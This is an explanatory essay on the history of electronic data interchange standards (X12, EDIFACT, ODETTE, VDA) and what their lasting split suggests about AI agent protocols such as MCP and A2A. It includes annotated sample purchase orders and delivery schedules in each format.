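# What the split in EDI standards suggests about AI agent protocols

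## EDI, agent protocols and the terms needed to compare them

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of business documents, such as orders, invoices and delivery schedules, between companies' computers in strictly formatted messages. The first common formats date from the 1960s, and EDI still carries much of the routine traffic between manufacturers, retailers, railways and health insurers. Its users never settled on one standard. Companies in North America mostly use a family of formats called X12, much of the rest of the world uses EDIFACT, and some industries wrote their own, as European car makers did with ODETTE.

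Since late 2024, AI companies have published similar rules, called agent protocols, that let AI systems connect to software tools, data and one another. These protocols are new enough that their users could still split into camps, as EDI users did, or settle on one design and later find it too hard to leave. EDI is a useful comparison because its split is old, well documented and still in place.

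### How one purchase order travels

Before EDI, a company typed an order into its computer, printed it and mailed it, and the supplier typed it into another computer. *Guidelines for the Evaluation of Electronic Data Interchange Products* (Garguilo and Markovitz, 1996) lists the problems as days of delay, too much paper and copying errors. Telephone lines removed the postal delay, but each pair of early users agreed on a private format, so a company with many partners had to handle many formats. Industry groups wrote shared standards so that companies would no longer have to do this.

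Software normally reads EDI messages, and people step in only for errors, quality checks and special cases, according to *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 161-2, Electronic Data Interchange (EDI)* (1996), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set EDI rules for federal agencies. A clerk who finds "2 doz." in the wrong box of a paper form can work out that the customer wants 24. An EDI program can handle only what its programmers provided for, so the companies exchanging messages have to agree on everything in advance.

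Suppose a chain of garages orders 200 brake pads from a parts maker. The chain's purchasing program writes the order to a plain data file. A translator, software that converts data from one format to another, reads the file and builds the message from small parts. The smallest is the data element, such as a date, a quantity or a code for a unit of measure. Related elements form a segment. For example, a city, a state, a postal code and a country code make up a location segment. Segments in a fixed order form the message, which X12 calls a transaction set. The translator then groups messages of the same type and wraps all the groups for one partner in an electronic envelope called the interchange. The envelope's header gives the sender, the receiver, the time, the standard and its version, and a control number. Its trailer repeats the control number and gives the number of groups, so the receiver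 can check that nothing is missing.

When Garguilo and Markovitz wrote, the envelope usually went to a value-added network (VAN), a commercial network that kept it in the seller's electronic mailbox until the seller's computer collected it. The seller's translator then checked the version and syntax and wrote the data out for the seller's own order program. Under X12, the seller's software can return a functional acknowledgment, a message that reports whether the order was accepted or rejected and lists any syntax errors. This acknowledgment covers only the form of the message. To promise delivery of the brake pads, the seller sends a separate message called a purchase order acknowledgment.

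### The six layers of agreement

For this to work, the partners must agree on six layers. Transport is how the envelope travels. The EDI standards leave it open, and under NIST's definition even a tape carried by hand between buildings counts as EDI. Syntax is the set of rules for writing, separating and wrapping data, such as which character ends an element and how a segment begins. The message type identifies the document and fixes which segments it contains and in what order. Data elements and codes carry the meaning, so both programs must use the same code for "dozen", for example.

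The fifth layer is the set of options in use, which newcomers tend to overlook. Standards committees leave choices open so that many industries can use the same message. For example, Garguilo and Markovitz point out that in the X12 reply to a request for quotation, a supplier may put pricing in the header or line by line. Both versions comply with the standard, but a program that checks only one place will miss a price in the other. Industries, large companies and governments therefore publish implementation guides that specify which options they use.

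The contract is the sixth layer. Aronoff and Hsing (1995), in *An Analysis of ANSI ASC X12 and UN/EDIFACT Electronic Data Interchange Standards*, describe trading partner agreements, either generic or negotiated pair by pair, that set the ground rules for an exchange. They also use a comparison to show why agreement on one layer does not bring agreement on the next. Two English-speaking cardiologists understand each other easily, but an English-speaking cardiologist and a French-speaking art teacher lack both a common language and a common body of knowledge, so a dictionary would solve only part of their problem.

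### X12, EDIFACT and ODETTE

X12 is a standard developed by a US committee of the same name, which the American National Standards Institute chartered in 1979. The committee lists supply chains, defence and health care among the standard's users, and reports that North American railways alone exchange millions of X12 messages each day. EDIFACT is the United Nations standard, which companies use worldwide for trade, transport and customs. ODETTE is an organization that European vehicle makers formed in 1984, according to Odette's *A network of automotive supply chain professionals*. The name also refers to the messages the organization designed and to a file transfer protocol it defined in 1986.

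Calling two formats "incompatible" is vague unless one names the layer at which they differ, as ODETTE shows. Its older messages follow EDIFACT syntax but have their own separately versioned segments, according to SAP's (2020) guide to its integration software. A program written for EDIFACT could therefore split such a message into its parts correctly and still have no definitions for them. Odette's *Digital Messaging* states that the organization's current guidelines use the United Nations' standard messages, so the gap between ODETTE and EDIFACT has largely closed, though the gap between EDIFACT and X12 remains. IBM's *Common EDI Standards* lists a second format for European car making, VDA, which separates data by position instead of by marker characters.

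### AI agents and their protocols

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software, often over many steps. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* described agents that work alone for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. To do these things, an agent must connect to other programs, each with its own way of taking requests. If ten agents each need a custom connection to fifty tools, that makes 500 connections. With a common protocol, each agent and each tool needs only one, for a total of 60. Companies with private EDI formats had the same problem, and NIST similarly warns that without interoperability, agent developers may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

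Two protocols matter most here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) show how the protocols divide the work, using an order similar to the brake pad order. A restaurant's agent reads the stock system through MCP and asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through A2A. It then checks out through UCP, a commerce protocol, and uses AP2, a payment protocol, to prove that someone authorized the purchase. Jones and Blount write for the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, so they describe how the protocols ought to fit together. They add that more work is needed before the boundaries between them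 hold up in deployed systems.

These protocols fit the same six layers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement of its July release includes a sample call in which an application uses a tool to search for "otters". The call travels over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Its syntax is JSON-RPC, a common text format for requests between programs. Its message type is "tools/call", and its data are the tool's name and the search term.

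| Layer | EDI purchase order | MCP tool call | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Left open; in the 1990s usually a VAN | HTTP, in the sample call | HTTP or gRPC, a system for calls between programs |
| Syntax | X12 or EDIFACT rules | JSON-RPC | JSON, JSON-RPC or gRPC's own format |
| Message type | Purchase order | "tools/call" | Messages and tasks |
| Data elements and codes | The standard's dictionary and code lists | Inputs and outputs described tool by tool | Text, files or structured data; extensions such as UCP add fixed fields |
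| Options in use | Implementation guide, agreed beforehand | Version and client capabilities, sent with each request | Versions and extensions, listed on the agent's public "Agent Card" |
| Contract | Trading partner agreement | Outside the protocol | Outside the protocol; AP2 can add proof of authorization |

The columns differ most in the row for data elements and codes. EDI committees spent much of their effort on dictionaries that fix what each field means for every user. MCP and A2A standardize the envelope and a few general message types, and leave most of the content to whoever builds the tool or the agent. Two suppliers could both offer MCP connections and still use different names for price, quantity and delivery date. The designers can leave this open because an AI model on the other end reads the descriptions. But even if everyone adopted MCP, they would have agreed on less than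 two companies do when both adopt X12.

### Network effects, switching costs and lock-in

Four terms from economics describe what happens once people start to adopt a standard, and a messaging app can illustrate them. A network effect is the rise in a standard's value to each user as more of that user's partners adopt it. The app is useless to its only user and becomes more useful with every friend who joins. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, used the telephone to make the same point. The people already on the app are its installed base. The switching cost is the burden of leaving, which includes giving up old conversations, learning a new program and persuading friends to follow. Lock-in occurs when a whole circle of friends would prefer another app but each of them stays because the others do.

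Network effects can also be indirect. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of computer hardware, whose owners gain from new buyers because a larger market attracts more software. Similarly, as more AI applications support MCP, toolmakers have more reason to offer an MCP connection, even though a user of one application does not care how many strangers use MCP. The direct effect was stronger in EDI, because a company chose the format that its own customers and suppliers could read.

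Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, write that lock-in "is seldom absolute". People do change messaging apps, for example, usually when much of their circle switches at about the same time.

### Convergence, fragmentation and entrenchment

People discussing standards often confuse convergence, lasting fragmentation and entrenchment. Convergence means that nearly everyone comes to use one standard. Lasting fragmentation means that incompatible standards remain in use for many years. Entrenchment means that an early choice has become so hard to undo that it stays even if something better exists. Entrenchment can occur with either convergence or fragmentation, because it describes how hard standards are to change, not how many a field has.

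The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of convergence with entrenchment. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that the rival Dvorak layout was better and that typists were stuck with the worse one. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the details. Klemperer notes that in the 1800s there was clearly a chance that someone would later design a better keyboard, and that it is hard to see what could have persuaded typists to wait for it. This holds whether or not David was right about Dvorak.

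EDI standards remain split and entrenched. In 1996 NIST looked forward to cooperation among the standards bodies, then harmonization, and eventually a single family of standards for everyone. Thirty years later, X12 still carries millions of transactions a day, and Odette says EDIFACT "still forms the backbone" of messaging between car makers and their suppliers.

A protocol can be widely used without being entrenched. In July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits almost half a billion times a month, and the protocol's maintainers still removed the opening handshake that earlier versions relied on, even though some developers have to rewrite code as a result.

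Early choices can also matter because later adopters go where their partners already are, so the first adopters' tastes count for more than everyone else's. Klemperer calls this "excess early power" and distinguishes it from "excess inertia", which means that it is too hard for a field to move once it has a standard. A government worried about early power has to act before most users have chosen, but it can address inertia later by making it easier to switch.

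Convergence is not necessarily better than fragmentation. A field that converges gets more of the benefit of a common network but, as Farrell and Klemperer point out, it loses some variety and the chance that a design that looks worse today would have turned out better.

### What a historical precedent can show

Garguilo and Markovitz report that many X12 users in the 1990s regarded a move to EDIFACT as a cost with little financial return. In 1995, the X12 committee voted to keep developing X12, the older standard. A single history can show that a mechanism operates, and this one is good evidence that switching costs can prolong a split after a standards body has decided to end it.

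EDI is poor evidence of how often splits between standards last. Economic theory does not settle the question, since Klemperer notes that its models allow both excess inertia and the opposite, "excess momentum", in which users abandon an old standard too readily. Case histories are a biased sample because splits that last for decades attract more study than those that close within two years. For estimating odds, X12, EDIFACT and ODETTE are close to one observation rather than three, because they developed in the same years among companies that traded with one another, and EDIFACT's designers borrowed from X12.

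A precedent is more useful for identifying the conditions under which a mechanism worked, because one can then look for those conditions elsewhere. Agent protocols share several of the conditions found in EDI, including network effects, optional features and a growing installed base. The condition most likely to be missing is that programs cannot interpret messages their programmers did not foresee.

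## How industries and regions came to have their own EDI standards

The first companies that wanted to exchange orders by computer had no standard to follow. The American retailer Sears started a private network for its suppliers in 1967, and the drug distributor McKesson introduced its own ordering format in 1970, according to the *EDI Standards Reference Guide* (1989) by the market research firm INPUT. By 1989, some 800 suppliers used the Sears network, and about 14,000 pharmacies ordered through McKesson's. Butler Cox's *Electronic Data Interchange* (1987) reports that another retailer, K-Mart, defined its own formats in the 1970s because no accepted ones existed.

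Other companies used a private format simply because they thought it was quicker, an attitude that INPUT sums up as "I have enough to worry about without worrying about standards". Some of the early incompatibility was intentional, because companies wanted to lock in their customers, who would be unlikely to pay for a second, incompatible system once they had installed the first.

### US freight, groceries and general business

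Railways and road hauliers were the first to develop EDI, according to du Rivault and Jeanneau's *L'histoire de l'EDI dans l'automobile* (2008), the French edition of a history that American and French car industry groups published jointly. A format designed for one customer would have been of little use to a carrier, which serves many shippers and often hands freight on to other carriers. By the 1970s the carriers were working through the Transportation Data Coordinating Council (TDCC), a non-profit with open membership. The council wrote separate sets of formats for rail, road, sea and air, covering waybills, manifests and other freight documents. It later wrote a related set for public warehouses at the request of two warehouse associations. All of these formats were for moving and storing goods, so a factory could not use them to order steel.

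American grocers had their own EDI standard, the Uniform Communications Standard (UCS). The Uniform Code Council, which had already created the bar code on grocery packages, also ran UCS, so grocers started with common product numbers and an organization that could manage the messages. When checkout scans showed that stock had fallen below a set level, the store's system could generate a UCS order to the wholesaler.

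According to Information Builders' *A Brief History of Electronic Data Interchange*, the X12 committee, which dates from 1979, had the wider task of writing a uniform standard for transactions between industries. It built on the TDCC's work and concentrated on general business documents such as purchase orders and invoices. But INPUT's 1989 survey lists twelve industries, from farm supplies to textiles, that were writing their own implementation guides for X12. Some had good reasons to do so. A chemical company, for example, may ship acid diluted to 50 percent but bill for it at full concentration, so its messages need details that a stationer's don't. INPUT also calls the X12 organization "inherently domestic in its focus", which left foreign partners, customs offices and ports abroad largely outside its plans.

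American car makers took longer to adopt X12. They began using EDI in the early 1970s. Du Rivault and Jeanneau write that its use was growing so fast then that no car company had time to wait for standards, and that nobody saw the point of them anyway. Each car maker created a format for its main suppliers and eventually required all its suppliers to use it. A car maker might use several formats with the same supplier, one for each application. Suppliers paid outside firms to translate between formats, and larger suppliers dropped many small ones because supporting them took too much time and effort.

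In 1982 executives from Chrysler, Ford and General Motors founded the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) to work on shared problems. The group began with its own formats in 1983 and moved to a subset of X12 for car making in 1984. Customers' requirements still differed under the common standard, and AIAG's 1991 guide to 14 X12 messages had to document those of 21 customers. The three big car makers were also slow to give up their private formats. INPUT found in 1989 that the fastest adopters of X12 were companies such as Navistar and Mack Truck, which had never built private systems.

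### British trade and retail

Britain had two separate efforts to set EDI standards, one for foreign trade and one for shops. Exporters faced the worst paperwork. INPUT cites estimates that a single international shipment could involve 28 organizations and more than 40 documents, at a cost of $300 to $400. The government's trade procedures board, SITPRO, promoted EDI to reduce this paperwork and helped set standards for it, as Giblin (1991) notes in *The Impact of Electronic Data Interchange, EDI, on Irish Foreign Trade*. For shipping documents, European traders could use the Guidelines for Trade Data Interchange, a format from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

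The Article Number Association, the British counterpart of the Uniform Code Council, developed TRADACOMS for domestic trade. It was in use from 1982, and INPUT expected it to have more than 2,000 users by the end of 1989. Information Builders instead credits TRADACOMS to SITPRO and the customs service and describes it as a standard for transatlantic trade, probably confusing the two British efforts. INPUT was writing while TRADACOMS was still spreading, and its account fits Butler Cox's report that most suppliers to British retailers were themselves British. Those suppliers had little reason to want a format that foreign companies could read, and Butler Cox expected any change to an international standard to come only in the long term.

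### German, British and French car makers

The German car industry's electronic format grew out of paper forms. A committee of the VDA, the industry's association, standardized packing lists, invoices and waybills in the early 1970s, and in 1977 the association decided to do the same for electronic messages. Its first message, a delivery instruction for suppliers, was in use from April 1978, a year before the X12 committee existed. An invoice followed in 1982 and a shipping notice in 1984. The VDA wrote these messages for its own members, and a parts maker abroad had to use them unchanged.

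British car makers also had a national format by 1984. Volunteers from Ford and Vauxhall wrote it with suppliers' representatives through the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT).

The French started later. After the oil shock of 1973, and with Japanese competition growing, European car makers took up Toyota's just-in-time method, in which parts arrive shortly before the assembly line needs them. They began to supplement monthly delivery schedules with weekly or daily ones sent by telex, which some suppliers' machines took more than eight hours to receive. Butler Cox describes a European car maker that lost patience with telex after sending a message 45 metres long. Two managers, one at PSA and one at Renault, studied the problem before they knew each other. Both concluded that a private format would make life too hard for suppliers and that the two companies needed a common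 one.

The proposal for a European standard came from Britain. Colin Antony, chief accountant at Ford's British company, and the SMMT approached the other national industries, and delegates from eight countries began meeting monthly in Brussels. The VDA already had a working standard and stood to lose it. The standard's author arranged a meeting in France to win support against the British plan, but the attendees rejected the German format almost unanimously. According to du Rivault and Jeanneau, they thought it was too narrow and conflicted with both X12 and the UNECE guidelines. Du Rivault worked for the French supplier Valeo and helped prepare the French position, so this account comes from one side of the dispute.

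The delegates decided that national associations, not individual companies, would sign the agreement. France had no association that covered both car makers and suppliers, so managers from PSA, Renault and Valeo wrote to suppliers in October 1984 and invited them to create one. The new association, GALIA, started with about 70 members. Odette began the same year, with the VDA among the signatories. It based its messages on the UNECE guidelines, and the first ones covered delivery instructions, shipping notices and invoices. Odette first made contact with AIAG only around 1990, although Ford and General Motors made cars in both Europe and North America.

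### Japan's closed supplier groups

Each Japanese car maker traditionally bought from a closed circle of suppliers that sold only to it. From the 1970s the members of these circles exchanged files in private formats, which nobody outside needed to read. The car makers later began to buy parts from other groups, and a supplier that wanted a new customer then had to add another network connection, set of programs and set of procedures. The associations of car makers and parts makers, JAMA and JAPIA, set up committees on electronic commerce in 1998. In 2000, more than twenty years after the VDA's first message, the car makers' committee chose EDIFACT as the basis for a common standard.

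### EDIFACT at the United Nations

By the mid-1980s the X12 committee and UNECE had been working independently on standards with overlapping purposes. A joint UN committee brought them together and published an agreed syntax in October 1986. The name EDIFACT also dates from 1986. The UN chartered the work in January 1988 and approved the first message, an international invoice, later that year.

EDIFACT had to carry the documents of international trade, which pass between exporters, carriers, banks, ports and customs offices. Europeans and North Americans did most of the work on the standard. Observers from Asia attended meetings, but Asia had no official coordinator, unlike Europe and North America. Countries around the Pacific that were just starting with EDI, such as Australia and Korea, mostly adopted X12 or TDCC formats because few EDIFACT messages were ready.

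Odette faced the same choice when EDIFACT's promoters asked it to join them. Its messages were nearly finished, and waiting would have delayed them by at least two years. Odette went ahead with its own messages and promised to move to EDIFACT once the UN messages met car makers' needs.

### Why small groups agreed first

According to Giblin, dominant companies generally imposed private formats first, industries then wrote shared ones, the United States and Britain developed national standards, and the UN later approved EDIFACT. Industry standards did not serve companies that wanted to exchange messages outside their own industry, and national standards later caused similar problems for companies exchanging messages across borders. Each standard largely covered only the trade its founders regularly did.

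| Standard | Who convened it | Documents it had to carry | Partners left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDCC | US carriers and shippers | Freight and warehouse documents | Companies that wanted to exchange orders and invoices |
| UCS | US grocery trade | Grocery orders and deliveries | Suppliers' customers in other trades |
| X12 | American National Standards Institute | General business documents | Foreign companies and authorities |
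| TRADACOMS | UK Article Number Association | Domestic trade documents | Suppliers and customers abroad |
| VDA | German car industry association | Delivery schedules, invoices, shipping notices | Foreign car industries |
| Odette | Eight national car industries | The same documents, across Europe | American and Japanese car industries |
| Japanese private formats | Each car maker | Its own orders and schedules | Everyone outside its supplier group |
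| EDIFACT | UNECE, with X12 | International trade documents | Most of Asia, at first |

A company gains most from using EDI with the partners it sends the most documents to, who are often in its own industry or country. It is also easier to agree on a standard with these partners, because they already use similar forms and may belong to the same association. The German car industry's association, the VDA, dates from 1901, whereas the French car industry had to create one, GALIA, before it could sign any agreement. In the American metals industry, steel and aluminium companies coordinated their EDI work through their associations, but copper and brass companies took no part. Observers told INPUT that those companies lacked an association strong enough to organize them.

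Large buyers greatly sped up agreement within a group because they could make EDI a condition of business. Butler Cox reports that Renault and Fiat told all their British dealers to install computers for sending orders, and that another car maker insisted that every significant supplier accept orders by EDI. Competition also led suppliers to adopt EDI. Five major toolmakers served the engineering industry in the English West Midlands. After two of them began to take orders by EDI, another lost 24 percent of its business, and before long all five accepted electronic orders.

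A buyer with that much power can choose a format for hundreds of suppliers but not for other buyers, so a supplier with three such customers may need three formats. Since the supplier bears most of the cost, the buyers have little reason to compromise. Odette still describes this problem, noting that car makers have the power to put standards into practice while suppliers cope every day with their customers' different requirements.

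Whether buyers compromised seems to have depended on how many suppliers they shared and how much they had already built. PSA and Renault were worried about the same suppliers and looked for a common format before either had its own. Detroit's car makers also shared suppliers, but each had imposed its own format before they founded AIAG. The Japanese makers had separate suppliers and managed without a common standard until they began to share them. For agent protocols, the comparable question is how much the large companies behind them depend on the same toolmakers and customers.

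### Sector standards and generic standards

*Institutionalisation of E-Business Standards* (Graham, Pollock and colleagues, 2003) restates a more general argument that users will commit to standards for their own sector, while IT vendors put their resources into generic standards that any sector can use. A parts maker that sends an engineer to committee meetings wants delivery schedules that its customers can read, and it gains nothing from a field for hospital records. A software company would rather write one product and sell it to both car makers and hospitals. As a result, the people who know the documents best and the people who write the software may end up on different committees.

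Graham and colleagues looked at a committee of OASIS, an information standards consortium, that was developing the Universal Business Language, a generic set of business documents. The process was supposedly open to everyone with an interest, but IT suppliers from the United States dominated it. A generic standard can therefore reflect the interests of those who write it, just as a sector standard does.

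The history of EDI supports the first half of the argument well. Car makers, grocers and retailers developed VDA, UCS, TRADACOMS and Odette for their own trades. X12 fits less easily because it was generic, yet users in many industries worked on it. But those users put much of their effort into industry guides, which were in effect sector standards within X12.

The line between users and vendors is also less clear than the argument implies. *Understanding the Evolution of Standards*, by Williams, Bunduchi and colleagues, describes how large insurers drove the development of a sector standard for long-term insurance in Britain. Financial advisers also had to use the standard. They bought their software from system suppliers and dealt with most insurers through online portals, and those suppliers and portals came to represent them in the standards process. Vendors do work on sector standards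 when their customers are in that sector, and small users may have no other representation.

### Were the early sector standards a mistake?

The US government wanted a single worldwide family of standards, but it did not see the early ones as a failure of planning, even though the split has lasted for decades. NIST's *Electronic Data Interchange (EDI)* (1996), the federal standard, acknowledges that some groups had immediate needs and that aiming for universality "would have unacceptably delayed" their standards. Alongside X12 and EDIFACT, NIST even approved a third family, HL7, which agencies could use for patient and clinical records but not for insurance claims or purchasing.

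The dates support NIST's point. German car makers were exchanging standard messages ten years before the UN approved its first one, and British retailers had a six-year start. Even in 1991, Giblin reported estimates that EDIFACT would not be generally adopted before the middle of the decade. The value of this head start is less certain. Butler Cox cites a bank's estimate that EDI could save between about $4 and $6.50 per document, but adds that few users had yet achieved large savings. It also points out that a company with only a few EDI partners might do better to translate separately for each than to agree on a common format.

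A universal standard might also have fitted nobody very well. Damsgaard and Truex argue in *Binary trading relations and the limits of EDI standards* that companies continually test and renegotiate an EDI standard as they trade, so it must mean something different to them than to the institutions that issue it. If they are right, the 21 sets of customer requirements in AIAG's guide were a normal part of using a standard, and a single worldwide standard would have had many more sets. Computable's *Standards too many and too late* (2001) says that EDI was "never truly open", but that each system worked well within a significant group of users.

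This defence is most convincing for the VDA in 1978 and for K-Mart, which had no suitable standard to join. It is weaker for companies that chose a private format to keep their customers, and for the VDA's resistance in the 1980s, when the UNECE guidelines already offered a wider basis. It also covers the benefits to each group more fully than the harm to companies at its edges, such as the small American suppliers that lost business.

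NIST's concern about delay justifies starting without a universal standard, but not keeping separate standards once a wider one is ready. By then, however, the companies that had started early had the most to replace, which helps explain why Mack Truck moved to X12 faster than General Motors.

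## Why similar EDI formats could not read each other

A person comparing an X12 order with an EDIFACT order can match most of the fields in a few minutes. But a program written for one standard stops at the first characters of the other, and a programmer who fixes that failure soon runs into another. Later failures, which involve the meaning of a message's codes rather than its punctuation, are harder to fix.

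### One order written twice

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the chain of garages from the earlier example, here City Garages, orders 200 brake pads at 14.25 each and 60 oil filters at 6.75 each, for delivery on 15 December. In X12 a purchase order is transaction set 850. This one follows the sample in Orderful's *Purchase Order (850)*, a guide from an EDI software company:

```
ISA*00*          *00*          *ZZ*GARAGECHAIN    *ZZ*PARTSMAKER     *261201*0930*U*00401*000000042*0*T*>~
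GS*PO*GARAGECHAIN*PARTSMAKER*20261201*0930*42*X*004010~
ST*850*0001~
BEG*00*SA*4711**20261201~
DTM*002*20261215~
N1*BY*CITY GARAGES~
PO1*1*200*EA*14.25**VN*BP-7~
PO1*2*60*EA*6.75**VN*OF-3~
CTT*2~
SE*8*0001~
GE*1*42~
IEA*1*000000042~
```

The asterisk separates data elements, and the tilde ends a segment. The line breaks only make the message easier to read, and the count below excludes them.

The EDIFACT purchase order has the name ORDERS. The version below uses D.96A, a United Nations directory of message definitions from 1996, and takes most of its segments from an annotated sample by GS1, the organization that manages retail bar code numbers:

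```
UNB+UNOA:3+GARAGECHAIN+PARTSMAKER+261201:0930+42'
UNH+1+ORDERS:D:96A:UN'
BGM+220+4711+9'
DTM+137:20261201:102'
DTM+2:20261215:102'
NAD+BY+++CITY GARAGES'
LIN+1++BP-7:VN'
QTY+21:200:PCE'
PRI+AAA:14.25'
LIN+2++OF-3:VN'
QTY+21:60:PCE'
PRI+AAA:6.75'
UNS+S'
CNT+2:2'
UNT+14+1'
UNZ+1+42'
```

Here the plus sign separates elements, the apostrophe ends a segment, and the colon divides an element into components.

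| Content | X12 | EDIFACT |
|---|---|---|
| Start of envelope: sender, receiver, time, control number | ISA | UNB |
| Start of a group of similar messages | GS | UNG, optional and absent here |
| Start and type of message | ST | UNH |
| Order number and date | BEG | BGM and the first DTM |
| Requested delivery date | DTM | Second DTM |
| Buyer | N1 | NAD |
| Product, quantity and price | PO1 | LIN, QTY and PRI |
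| End of the product lines | None | UNS |
| Number of product lines | CTT | CNT |
| End of message, with a count of its segments | SE | UNT |
| End of group | GE | UNE, absent here |
| End of envelope | IEA | UNZ |

Much of the content is in codes. An original order, as opposed to a change or a cancellation, is 00 in X12 and 9 in EDIFACT. The unit for a single item is EA ("each") in X12 and PCE ("piece") in EDIFACT. Some codes are the same in both, such as BY for the buyer and VN for the vendor's item number.

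### Where a parser fails

A parser is the part of a translator that splits a message into its pieces. An X12 parser first looks for the letters ISA, so it rejects a file that starts with UNB.

If a programmer removes that check, the parser still fails, a little later. The X12 header has a fixed length, so the parser can read the separators from fixed positions. The fourth character separates elements, and the 106th ends a segment. In the EDIFACT order, the fourth character is a plus sign, which happens to be the correct element separator, but the 106th is a 2, the last digit of the first DTM segment. The parser would therefore end a segment at every 2 in the file, including those inside dates.

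An EDIFACT parser has the opposite problem with the X12 order. The original syntax standard, ISO's *Electronic data interchange for administration, commerce and Transport (EDIFACT)* (1988), treats the asterisk as ordinary text and doesn't include the tilde in its character sets. The X12 order contains no apostrophe, so the parser would reach the end of the file without finding the end of the first segment.

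Separators are easy to change, though, and EDIFACT has an optional opening segment, UNA, in which a sender can declare different ones. If the programmer replaced every asterisk in the X12 order with a plus sign and every tilde with an apostrophe, an EDIFACT parser could split the order correctly, but it would have no definitions for BEG, N1 or PO1. It would have one for DTM, which both standards use for dates. But X12 puts the date code and the date in two separate elements, while EDIFACT makes them components of a single element and adds a third component for the date format. The parser would therefore find the code for a requested delivery but no date in the same element.

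Commercial translation software routinely handled all these differences, but it cost money. MCP and A2A already avoid the first failures because both usually send JSON, which any JSON parser can split into named parts. Those failures were also the easiest to fix in EDI.

### The same schedule in ODETTE and VDA

Car makers relied on another document, the delivery schedule, which lists how many parts to deliver on which dates. Suppose a car maker has a firm need for 200 brake pads on 15 December and plans to take 150 more a week later. In ODETTE's older format, DELINS, the message could be:

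```
UNH+1+DELINS:3::OD'
MID+5001+261201'
SDT+P100'
BDT+C200'
CSG+C200'
ARD+BP-7+:PCE+4711'
DEL+261215+200:::1'
DEL+261222+150:::4'
UNT+9+1'
```

MID gives the number and date of the schedule. SDT identifies the seller, BDT the buyer and CSG the place of delivery. ARD gives the part and the order number, and each DEL segment gives a date and a quantity. The final digit in DEL follows *EDI Implementation Guidelines DELINS OD 3* (2021) from the car seat maker Adient, where 1 means a firm quantity and 4 a planned one. Like other older ODETTE messages, this one uses EDIFACT's punctuation but not its segment definitions.

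The German format, VDA 4905, relies on fixed positions instead of separators. Each record is 128 characters wide, and VDA's *Delivery Instruction with EDI* (1996) lists the place of every field. A schedule consists of a header record, a record with the part number and unloading point, one or more records with dates and quantities, and a trailer. For the brake pads, the record with the dates would start as follows, with 45 blanks after it:

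```
51301261124000000872611230000001000000000001900261215000000200261222000000150000000
```

| Positions | Characters | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 51301 | Record type 513, version 01 |
| 6–11 | 261124 | Date the buyer booked in the last delivery |
| 12–25 | 00000087261123 | Number and date of its delivery note |
| 26–37 | 000000100000 | Quantity of the last delivery |
| 38–47 | 0000001900 | Running total received |
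| 48–62 | 261215000000200 | First date and quantity |
| 63–77 | 261222000000150 | Second date and quantity |
| 78–83 | 000000 | End of schedule |

If a sender's program drops one zero from the delivery note number, everything after it moves one place to the left. The first date becomes 612150, which is impossible, and the first quantity becomes 2,002. In EDIFACT, a missing digit would normally damage only its own field. IBM also notes that VDA messages have no common envelope and that the four-digit message number, here 4905, does not appear in the data.

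The last delivery in this example was 100 pieces, not 100,000. EdiFabric's *VDA 4905 Delivery Instruction* includes a sample file in which the last delivery is written as 000000346000 and the running total as 0000019427. A delivery of 346,000 would make no sense with a running total of 19,427, so the last three digits of the delivery field are almost certainly decimals. VDA's English document, which the association describes as an excerpt, gives only the field's length and position. A programmer working from it alone could parse every record correctly but read a quantity as a thousand times too large.

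SAP (2010) described VDA's format as being replaced by EDIFACT. But Mercedes-Benz's *Electronic Data Interchange Manual* (2023) still specifies VDA 4905 for standard deliveries to warehouses, while a guide from MBExtra on the same supplier website uses an X12 planning schedule. Adient's *EDI Implementation Guide VDA4905* (2021) is another guide for the same kind of document.

### NIST's comparison of X12 and EDIFACT

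In their 1995 comparison for NIST, Aronoff and Hsing found no type of information that only one of the standards could represent. Both standards consist of rules for building messages, plus directories of finished ones, and both nest the parts of a message in the same way. Neither set of rules seemed likely to produce better messages. The messages would still differ, because the chance that separate groups will solve a complex problem identically "approaches zero".

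The envelopes differ more visibly. The X12 interchange header is always 106 bytes long, while Aronoff and Hsing give a range of 52 to 225 bytes for the EDIFACT header. Their minimum includes at least one character for each optional element, so a header that omits these elements can be shorter. The City Garages header, for example, is 49 bytes. Fixed-length headers are quicker to process and variable-length ones can save space, and Aronoff and Hsing considered neither clearly better. The X12 header also has room for authorization information, which defence agencies and railways could use to mark their data. The EDIFACT header has optional fields for processing priority and the type of agreement between the partners.

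The two committees also had different ideas about grouping messages. X12 fixes which message types may share a group, and most groups allow only one type. Aronoff and Hsing describe EDIFACT as more flexible, letting a sender bundle messages to suit the receiver's departments. However, EDIFACT's 1988 syntax standard restricted each group to one message type. ISO/TC 154's *ISO 9735 (EDIFACT Syntax) Frequently Asked Questions* dates the change that allowed mixed groups to version 4, which ISO approved in 1998.

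The finding that X12 and EDIFACT were equally capable applies to their design rules, but a company could use only messages that a committee had already written. In 1995 EDIFACT had almost no messages for health care, whereas X12 had a detailed insurance claim that could cover several doctors, patients and insurers. X12 also had a structure for binary data, such as images, which EDIFACT then lacked. X12 was therefore the only real option for a hospital choosing a standard that year. This gap fits awkwardly with the finding of equal capability, though Aronoff and Hsing attribute it to EDIFACT's youth.

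### What conversion loses

Aronoff and Hsing also found that converting a message from one standard to the other generally loses some of its meaning, because the two formats are not fully comparable. This can happen even when both standards can express the same distinction, since a converter can only pass on what the sender wrote, and the receiving format may require details the sender left out.

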